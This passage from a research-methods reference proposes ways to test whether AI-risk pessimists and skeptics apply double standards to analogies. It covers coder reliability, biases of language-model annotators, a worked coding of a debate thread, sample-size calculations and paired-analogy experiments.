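Researchers need to know whether the unwelcome analogies were simply worse before they can call a gap a double standard. People outside the debate could rate each analogy without knowing which side it helps, but researchers would have to remove AI from the text to hide this. For example, raters might read about something that behaves well while it is weak and later becomes much stronger than its keepers, along with a list of ways it does and doesn't resemble a chimpanzee. They would then judge how much one could learn about it from the chimpanzee's history.

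If raters don't know that a disguised analogy is about AI, they can't use what they know about AI to decide which differences matter. A second group with technical knowledge could rate the undisguised analogies. If the two sets of ratings lead to different results, the researchers should report both.

### How far coders agree

Researchers usually report agreement between coders as Krippendorff's alpha,

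$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}},$$

or as Cohen's kappa, which works similarly. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In a study by Visser and colleagues, two trained coders used a decision tree to sort arguments from the Clinton–Trump debate into 60 types. They reached a kappa of 0.72, which is good for this kind of work. Visser and colleagues also describe an earlier project in which coders with minimal training reached only 0.1, which rose to 0.31 after more training and better guidelines.

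However, only 12 of the 505 arguments in the debate were analogies. Visser and colleagues measured agreement on a random tenth of the arguments, which probably included one or two analogies, so the 0.72 is hardly evidence of how well coders recognize them. An overall figure can also hide weaker agreement on a rare category. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026), two coders sorted 183 texts into three categories with a kappa of 0.74, but their agreement on the rarest category, which ended up with three texts, was only 0.50. In a study of double standards, the rare category might be challenges to welcome analogies, and half of the scrutiny gap depends on them.

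Coding the form of an attack is harder than recognizing an argument. In *LPAttack* (2022), coders described the logic by which one debater attacked another. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.63 for separate parts of a debate and 0.49 for whole debates. *Flee the Flaw* (2024) reports agreement (alpha) of 0.54 for choosing a template that describes what is wrong with a fallacious argument. Agreement was lowest on faulty generalizations. Most disagreements there arose because one coder thought no template fit, often because the argument left too much unstated.

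Ratings of quality may be the weakest part of the protocol. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) compared experts' ratings of arguments with those of crowd workers, people paid to do small tasks online. Agreement (alpha) was at most 0.21 for debate forums and 0.53 for question-and-answer forums. One rater missed the irony in an argument and called the argument very weak, while another thought the irony made it highly effective. If individual raters of analogies had an alpha of only 0.21, researchers would have to average about 15 ratings per analogy to reach a reliability of 0.8. Averaging wouldn't help if experts and the public consistently value different things.

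Coders can improve with practice. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes training people to find unstated premises. Agreement rose as the researchers refined their guidelines, required coders to write out each premise and conclusion, and narrowed the range of texts that counted. They dropped one coder for inconsistent work. The inconsistency was greatest toward the end of each set, which is a good reason to keep coding sessions short.

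### Language models as coders

Coding thousands of responses by hand would take a long time, so researchers would probably use language models for much of it. The best recent evidence that this can work is *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026). The three researchers and 13 language models independently coded texts from 14 political science studies, using the same codebooks.

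| Tasks | Agreement among humans (alpha) | Agreement of models with humans, except the oldest model |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models mostly had trouble with the same texts as the humans. When the researchers rewrote one vague codebook, agreement among the humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that. Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several models and having people review the passages where the models disagree. That would suit responses to analogies, many of which are unclear.

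A model can agree with human coders on most items and still make errors that change a study's findings. Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, combined four models with five prompts to judge whether replies to YouTube videos were rational. Most combinations matched human coders about 85% of the time. But all of them found more rational replies under satirical videos than under other news videos, a difference that was not significant in the human coding. The models shared many errors, so a majority vote among them wouldn't remove the bias. For this task, combinations that scored better on a standard measure of performance were also more biased. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but researchers should check newer ones for the same bias. Stolwijk and colleagues also cite *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) as evidence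 that rewording a prompt can reverse a study's result.

To compare two camps, researchers need a coder that makes errors equally often for both. Suppose a model detects every challenge by pessimists but misses a fifth of those by skeptics. In the invented data from the start of this reference, it would code about 95% of the 220 responses correctly, but the skeptics' challenge rates would appear to be 48% and 24% instead of 60% and 30%. Their gap would shrink from 30 points to 24. Since the pessimists' gap is 40 points, the difference between the camps would grow from 10 points to 16.

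*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a difference between groups that depended on the coder. Four language models each labeled a higher share of TikTok comments as anti-immigrant for Germany's center-right CDU/CSU than for the far-right AfD. Crowd workers who coded 5,000 of the comments found roughly equal rates across the parties.

Who is speaking may also affect how models classify a statement. Vallejo Vera and Driggers, in *LLMs as annotators*, found that naming a party changed how models classified the same political statement. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, collected 192,000 assessments of statements on social, political and health topics from four models. The models generally agreed when they didn't know who had written a statement, according to *New Publication*, a University of Zurich notice about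 the study. Researchers should therefore remove names and websites before a model codes a response, because a name like "Yudkowsky" or "LeCun" would reveal the camp.

Not all the evidence points to political bias. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports that demographic differences among human annotators did little to explain whose labels the models matched, and that how much the annotators disagreed mattered more. But humans and models can also share a bias. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), an article's sentiment toward figures such as Hillary Clinton affected how left-wing it seemed to both human experts and models. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), which has models label analogies and other relations in arguments, repeats a warning that agreement among models is not evidence that they are correct.

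*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) repeated its coding with several models that had different political orientations, and its main findings held. A study of the AI debate could take the same precaution with models from different developers. It should also have people from both camps code a random sample of responses, because the models would be coding claims about systems like themselves, and the companies that train them have a stake in the debate.

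### Coding one thread

A thread from the adversarial collaboration shows how hard the decisions can be. In April 2023 Eve, a skeptic, posted an essay by Andrei Plakhov, who leads AI work at the technology company Yandex. The essay responded to a well-known thought experiment in which a factory owner tells an AI to make as many paper clips as possible, and the AI kills everyone to get more resources. Plakhov argued that engineers don't give machines unlimited goals like that, and that a real goal would include limits on time and resources.

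Wesley, from the concerned group, replied that machine learning researchers who worry about AI mostly don't hold the view Plakhov was attacking. Wesley thought a powerful enough system could take control from people without having an unlimited goal, and compared this to what happened to the other species of *Homo* after ours appeared. Two days later, Eve wrote that "evolutionary reasoning is misguided", because evolved agents have internal rewards, whereas rewards in AI training only select the numbers that make up a model. In the same message, Eve compared how language models and humans learn about the world, and argued that training grounds a model in "a robust humanlike attitude".

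| Comparison | Response | Plausible codes |
|---|---|---|
| The paper clip AI, which Eve raised through Plakhov's essay in order to reject it | Wesley disowns it, and Dean, another skeptic, calls it unrealistic | Not an analogy, or an analogy that all three challenged |
| Other species of *Homo*, from Wesley | Eve's remark about evolutionary reasoning | No challenge, or a difference shown to matter |
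| Humans as learners, from Eve | None | No challenge |

The hardest decision is whether Eve challenged Wesley's comparison at all. She made her remark during a discussion of a paper Wesley had linked to, so "evolutionary reasoning" most naturally refers to that paper's arguments. Wesley's comparison was about what a more capable species does to others, not about how evolution shapes goals. "No challenge" therefore seems the better code, but a coder who saw only the two comments could easily choose the other. *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance* (Ng, Cruickshank and Lee, 2025) found that models classify political statements less accurately when it is less clear what a statement is about, so a model might well miscode this exchange.

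Mapping the argument also raises a question about Eve's own comparison. If human attitudes depend on evolved internal rewards, and AI training creates nothing similar, then Eve's objection also counts against expecting humanlike attitudes in AI. Eve could answer that models learn those attitudes from human writing and feedback, without needing internal rewards. Nobody asked Eve about this, so we can't tell from the thread whether Eve was inconsistent.

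Dean's comments contain a clearer case of unequal demands, but a count restricted to analogies would miss it because it doesn't involve one. Dean criticized the paper for offering conjectures without evidence of actual behavior and for ignoring equally plausible scenarios. Dean then asserted, also without evidence, that power-seeking and wide-ranging goals would be positive attributes in a general AI.

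Depending on these decisions, the two skeptics challenged either three of four unwelcome comparisons or none of two. The first count includes the paper clip AI, which both rejected, and treats Eve's remark as a challenge to Wesley. The second leaves out the paper clip AI and treats the remark as a comment on the paper. Either way, the thread contains almost no comparisons that one skeptic offered and the other could have challenged, so it can't show how often they challenge welcome comparisons, which is the other rate needed to calculate their gap.

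Wesley disowned the paper clip AI, which supports the pessimists' conclusion, and let Eve's comparison with humans pass. A mechanical count would record that Wesley challenged the one welcome comparison and not the one unwelcome comparison, a gap of minus 100 points. That score would make Wesley the most self-critical pessimist possible. Wesley more likely wanted to talk about something else, since the next reply was about Eve's criticism of a different paper.

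### Silence and the habits of a venue

Silence about an analogy can mean that a person agreed with it, disagreed but was busy, thought someone else had already answered, or never saw it. If coders treat every silence as acceptance, they will count some people as lenient who disagreed with the analogy or never saw it.

Suppose the pessimists in the invented data challenged 10 of 50 welcome analogies and 30 of 50 unwelcome ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. Suppose also that they had never read 20 of the welcome analogies and five of the unwelcome ones they left unchallenged. Counting only the analogies they read, they challenged 10 of 30 welcome ones and 30 of 45 unwelcome ones, and the gap would be 33 points.

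Researchers can rarely find out what someone read, so they can restrict the count to people who replied to the post containing the analogy, and separately mark replies that quote the passage around it. Both rules leave out readers who saw the analogy and said nothing. Surveying a sample of those readers would help, though they might no longer remember what they thought.

The order of comments also affects the count. Once one reader has pointed out that nobody breeds chimpanzees for good behavior, others have little reason to repeat it, so an objection that ten people share may be written down only once. On a website where most people belong to one camp, someone has probably already made that camp's favorite objection, so individual members of the camp will look less critical than they would on a hostile site.

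Some venues also discourage challenges of every kind. A podcast guest may be too polite to challenge a host's weak comparison, and a newspaper column may have no replies. Subtracting one challenge rate from the other doesn't remove this effect. If the pessimists moved to a more polite venue and made half as many challenges, their rates would fall from 60% and 20% to 30% and 10%. The gap would shrink from 40 points to 20 even though their standards hadn't changed. Researchers should compare the camps within each venue and report the ratio between the two rates, which stays at three to one in this example.

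### How many responses would be enough

Chance alone would move the invented results around. Treating each response as independent, the standard error of the pessimists' gap, a measure of how far chance typically shifts it, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{50}} \approx 0.09,$$

or about 9 points. The skeptics' gap also has a standard error of about 9 points. Gaps of 40 and 30 points are therefore far too large to be due to chance. But the difference between the camps, 10 points, has a standard error of about 12. The data are compatible with anything from a pessimists' gap 34 points larger than the skeptics' to one 14 points smaller.

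To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.24 + 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.21)}{0.10^2} \approx 670$$

analogies in each of the four cells, which are the welcome and unwelcome analogies for each camp. That makes about 2,700 in total. The four decimals in the second bracket measure how much chance affects each challenge rate. For a difference of 5 points, researchers would need four times as many.

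The Clinton–Trump debate contained 12 analogies in about 17,000 words. At that rate, finding 2,700 analogies would take nearly four million words. It would probably take fewer in arguments about AI risk, where analogies seem much more common.

The required number of responses also rises if the same people appear repeatedly. If each author supplied ten responses per cell, and responses by the same author had a correlation of 0.1, researchers would need 1.9 times as many responses, or about 1,270 per cell. Using authors who respond to both welcome and unwelcome analogies would reduce this problem, because someone who argues with everything would raise both challenge rates instead of only one.

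More data won't resolve ambiguous responses like Eve's. Nakamura and colleagues recommend calculating a result twice, counting every ambiguous text one way and then the other. If a tenth of the responses in each cell were ambiguous, each challenge rate could vary by 10 points. Each camp's gap could then vary by 20 points, and the difference between the camps by 40. To be sure of a 10-point difference, researchers would have to get the ambiguous share below about 5%.

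Showing that a camp has a gap at all would be much easier. Researchers would need only about 95 welcome and 95 unwelcome analogies for that camp to detect a gap of 20 points, such as 60% versus 40%.

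## Testing both camps with paired analogies

If Wesley didn't challenge Eve's comparison, a coder can't tell whether Wesley thought it was sound or cared more about another point, but an experimenter can ask. If pessimists and skeptics all judge analogies from the same list, nobody has to guess what a lack of objection means, and neither camp can look harsher just because it encountered worse analogies.

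Each pair would contain two analogies with the same structure that outsiders rate about equally strong, one supporting the pessimists and the other supporting the skeptics. Each participant would see one analogy from each pair, chosen at random, so nobody could compare the two and make the answers match. With 12 pairs, a participant would judge six analogies that support their own camp and six that support the other. They would rate the strength of each from 0 to 10 and list any differences between the source case and AI that weaken it. A participant's rating gap is their average rating of the analogies that support their own camp minus their average rating of the rest.

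Bowes and colleagues built their political test similarly. They wrote 26 pairs of claims, and each person in the pretest rated 13 claims, all from different pairs. The researchers looked for pairs in which one claim appealed to liberals and the other to conservatives, then kept only those that all the rival researchers considered fair.

### One pair in full

Suppose the question is whether governments will control AI's dangers before AI does irreversible harm. Two industrial chemicals that the engineer Thomas Midgley helped develop in the 1920s make a fairly close pair of analogies.

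| | Welcome to skeptics | Welcome to pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Source case | CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans | Lead added to gasoline |
| Warning | In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer | In the 1920s doctors warned that the lead would poison people |
| Resistance | Manufacturers disputed the warning | Manufacturers disputed the warning |
| Outcome | Governments agreed in 1987 to limit CFCs, and the ozone layer is recovering | Companies sold leaded gasoline for decades, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021 |
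| Inference | Governments will probably control AI in time | Governments will probably act on AI too late |

Both arguments use a single case to support a claim about what will probably happen. A single case proves little, so a strict judge would rate both as weak. Someone who objects to the CFC analogy for this reason should object to the lead analogy too.

Most of the specific differences don't apply equally to both analogies, however. Unlike a chemical, AI might resist attempts to control it. This weakens the CFC analogy but strengthens the lead one, because governments that were slow to control a substance that couldn't resist may do even worse with AI. A pessimist who mentions AI's resistance only when judging CFCs is therefore being consistent. Governments also have far more experience of regulating new products than they had in the 1920s, which weakens the lead analogy.

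A raw count of disanalogies could therefore suggest a double standard where there is none. Researchers should isolate the objections that apply equally to both analogies in a pair, such as the objection that an analogy rests on a single case, and compare how often each camp raises them against analogies it welcomes and analogies it doesn't.

### Hiding the ending

In the pair that Barnett's critics argued about, the chimpanzee and the golden retriever, participants can tell from the animal which conclusion the analogy supports. Researchers can avoid this by using a historical case and withholding its outcome. For example, they can describe an unnamed chemical, the warning about it and the manufacturers' response. Participants then say what a past technology must have in common with AI to be a useful guide, and rate how informative this chemical's outcome would be. They learn what governments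 did only after answering.

Someone who rated the case 7 before an unwelcome ending and 2 after it needs to explain the change, but may have a good reason for it. A pessimist might infer from the quick agreement on CFCs that manufacturers had cheap substitutes, and reasonably decide that the case is a poor guide to AI. If the pessimist had already written that a useful case must lack easy substitutes, the lower rating follows from their own standard. But if pessimists mention substitutes only after the CFC ending, and never after the lead ending, this looks more like AgentMa's "disanalogy on demand".

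Participants should also rate how strongly the chemical's history would support the conclusion if AI resembled the chemical in the ways described and, separately, how likely the conclusion is. People easily confuse these two questions. A skeptic can be 95% sure that governments will control AI in time and still admit that the CFC story adds little support for that conclusion.

This doesn't remove the influence of prior beliefs, because someone's view of AI affects how much they think the remaining differences matter. Some skeptics expect governments to be slow but think AI will be fairly harmless anyway. Researchers could still use the second answer to compare them with pessimists who consider slow governments equally likely. If the pessimists rate the lead analogy higher, it can't be because they find its conclusion more likely.

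### The turnabout test

Philip Tetlock recommends that people check their own standards by imagining the sides reversed. In *Experts All the Way Down*, he gives the example of a test that measures how quickly people link flattering and unflattering words with black and white faces. Some psychologists treat the results as evidence of widespread unconscious racism. Tetlock asks readers to suppose that researchers used the same standards of evidence to find unconscious anti-Americanism among American Muslims. He expects liberals to be much more suspicious of the finding about anti-Americanism and conservatives to be much more suspicious of the one about racism, and he wants both groups to be suspicious of both.

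*Detecting and Punishing Unconscious Bias* (Tetlock, Mitchell and Anastasopoulos, 2013) reports an experiment on support for technology that detects unconscious attitudes. Liberals tended to favor using it to look for hidden racism in company managers, but not to look for hidden anti-Americanism in people applying for security jobs. Conservatives tended to do the reverse. A turnabout test is only reliable to the extent that its two cases match, so this result doesn't prove that either group was inconsistent. A liberal might think that racist managers are more common than disloyal applicants, or that a false accusation of disloyalty does more harm.

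A study of AI analogies would end with the turnabout test. Researchers would show participants the analogy they hadn't seen from each pair and ask whether their earlier objection applies to it too. Anyone who says no can explain why, which would help researchers find pairs that don't match. If the test came earlier, participants would see what the study was about and adjust their ratings. Some may guess anyway, since the LessWrong post *Reversal Tests in Argument and Debate* recommends the same check to people evaluating arguments.

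Researchers can also apply the test to their own questionnaire. In *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (2015), Duarte, Crawford and colleagues criticize a study that treated disagreement with environmentalist statements as "denial of environmental realities". They ask readers to imagine a field that published studies on "the denial of the benefits of free market capitalism". A questionnaire about AI would have the same fault if it described low ratings of the lead analogy as denial, or low ratings of the CFC analogy as alarmism.

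The choice of task can make one camp look fairer than it is. Duarte and colleagues describe research on school prayer by the psychologist Bob Altemeyer. People who scored high on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism were more favorable to mandatory Christian prayer than to mandatory Muslim prayer, while low scorers opposed both. Altemeyer concluded that the low scorers were fair-minded. But when Crawford asked about voluntary prayer, the low scorers favored Muslim over Christian prayer, a preference that their objection to compulsion had hidden.

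A skeptic who thinks analogies prove nothing would rate both the CFC and lead analogies zero, leaving no gap between the ratings, but might still judge trends or expert opinion one-sidedly. Some pairs should therefore use these other kinds of evidence, with the results reported separately.

### What the camps should agree on beforehand

Both camps should approve the paired analogies and the analysis plan before anyone collects data. Otherwise the camp that does worse can object, perhaps rightly, that the pairs were unfair. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* adds that opponents must accept in advance that a result confirming the other side's hypothesis casts doubt on their own.

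Bowes and colleagues set no cutoff for a meaningful difference because they considered any cutoff arbitrary. They planned to interpret the results together. A moderator who had not helped design the study analyzed the data, which was a good precaution, but each researcher could set their own criteria. Some focused on specific effect sizes and others on general patterns.

For the AI study, the camps could agree that a difference of less than half a point between their average rating gaps is too small to matter. Researchers would subtract the skeptics' average gap from the pessimists' and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference.

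- If the whole interval is above half a point, the result counts against the pessimists.
- If the whole interval is below minus half a point, it counts against the skeptics.
- If the whole interval lies between those values, it counts against anyone who claimed that one camp is clearly worse.
- Any other result is inconclusive.

The half-point rule is arbitrary, as Bowes and colleagues would point out, but it is better for both sides to accept such a rule beforehand than to argue about it afterwards.

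Even good rules may not produce a clear winner. Isch and colleagues describe adversarial collaborations as a promising way to break deadlocked debates, but Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) criticizes them for often ending with participants agreeing only that "more research is needed."

A more encouraging model comes from Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. Two groups of researchers disagreed about how people judge the share of minority faces in a display. The central question was whether people overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in their own community. The project went through these steps:

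1. Language models extracted and organized the two sides' claims, which helped the team to identify the central disagreements.
2. The models drafted experiments to test the claims.
3. The researchers refined the drafts and ran two experiments whose plans they had registered in advance. The experiments varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities.

People overestimated the share of minority faces, especially when those faces belonged to a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two groups moved closer in their confidence about the key hypotheses. Mellers and colleagues did not run a comparison without AI, so it is unclear whether the models contributed to this. The question could also be tested by experiment, unlike the question of whether AI will cause extinction by 2100. An experiment could also test whether people judge paired analogies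 unequally, so the AI camps might agree about that even if their forecasts stayed far apart.

Language models could search both camps' writing for analogies and draft several dozen pairs faster than people could. A biased model would do less damage here than in coding thousands of responses, because either camp could reject a pair. Mellers and colleagues also suggest that an AI tool can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer, but that seems less promising in a dispute about AI itself.

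### How many people and how many pairs

The number of participants depends on how much ratings vary. Suppose that one person's ratings of different analogies have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that people's true rating gaps have a standard deviation of 1 point. With six welcome and six unwelcome analogies per person, the variance of a measured gap is

$$\frac{2^2}{6} + \frac{2^2}{6} + 1^2 \approx 2.33.$$

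Now suppose that one camp's true gap is a full point larger than the other's. For an 80% chance that the whole confidence interval falls beyond the half-point limit, each camp needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 2.33}{(1 - 0.5)^2} \approx 146$$

people, or about 290 in total. If the camps are really equal, an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than half a point takes about 200 people per camp.

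The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration had 11 people per camp. With so few people, the interval would extend about 1.3 points on either side of the measured difference, which is too wide to fit within the half-point limits. A group of that size could show only that a camp has a gap, and only if the gap was about 1.3 points or more.

The camps may differ much less than this. In the studies by Bowes and colleagues, liberals and conservatives differed by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation, although those studies measured changes of belief. Researchers would need at least 1,570 people per camp to distinguish such a small difference from zero. Only 1,321 AI researchers answered the 2023 question about extinction, and many of them belong to neither camp.

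Adding people doesn't fix badly matched pairs. Let $b_P$ and $b_S$ be how much pessimists and skeptics favor their own side, and let $q$ be how much better the pessimistic analogies are on average. The pessimists' measured gap is then $b_P + q$ and the skeptics' is $b_S - q$, so the difference between them is

$$(b_P - b_S) + 2q.$$

Any difference in quality between paired analogies counts twice when researchers compare the camps, because it widens one camp's gap and narrows the other's by the same amount. If the analogies in a pair typically differ by 0.8 points, in either direction, the average over 12 pairs will typically be off by about 0.23 points and the comparison between camps by 0.46, almost the whole half-point limit. With 48 pairs, the error in the comparison falls to about 0.23, and different participants could judge different sets of 12. The mismatch cancels out when researchers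 average the two camps' gaps, so this design is much more reliable for testing whether people favor their own side than for testing which camp does so more.

Invented cases can be matched more closely than real ones. Researchers could describe the same imaginary chemical to all participants, then tell half that governments controlled it in time and half that they didn't, so that only the ending differs. But people may judge an imaginary history differently from a real one.

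To measure how many people apply a double standard, researchers need a reliable score for each person. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) scored bias in German politics by asking people to judge 20 claims about climate and security as true or false. They compared each person's accuracy when the correct answer suited the left with their accuracy when it suited the right. In a sample of 446 people, the score's reliability was 0.65, where 1 would be perfect. By the standard formula, raising it to 0.8 would take about 43 claims. If the same held for analogies, 12 per person would be too few to tell which individuals are biased.

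In both studies by Stolp and colleagues, the average participant looked biased to the left on climate and to the right on security. This could partly reflect which claims were harder, so a score of zero need not mean that someone is fair. They also selected claims on which people's political orientation predicted their answers. That makes sense for ranking people, but a study of how often double standards occur should draw its analogies from the actual debate, including ones that hardly divide anyone.

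### Experts who know the analogies

Many people in both camps have argued for years about analogies to nuclear weapons, evolution and chimpanzees. They may recall a standard reply instead of thinking about the argument again, so their ratings would partly reflect which replies they have read. Less familiar analogies, such as leaded gasoline, reduce this problem, but a person who judges them fairly may still judge the chimpanzee analogy unfairly. Researchers could include a few famous analogies and check whether the gap in ratings is larger for those.

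People may also judge analogies more fairly in a study than in public, because they know somebody is examining their fairness and they have no audience to impress. Those who agree to take part may also be fairer than the rest of their camp. To see how much this matters, researchers could ask participants for permission to code their past posts. If people with large rating gaps also tend to challenge mostly unwelcome analogies in public, the test measures something that affects the debate. Without such a link, a small gap in the study would be little evidence of how fairly the same people argue online.
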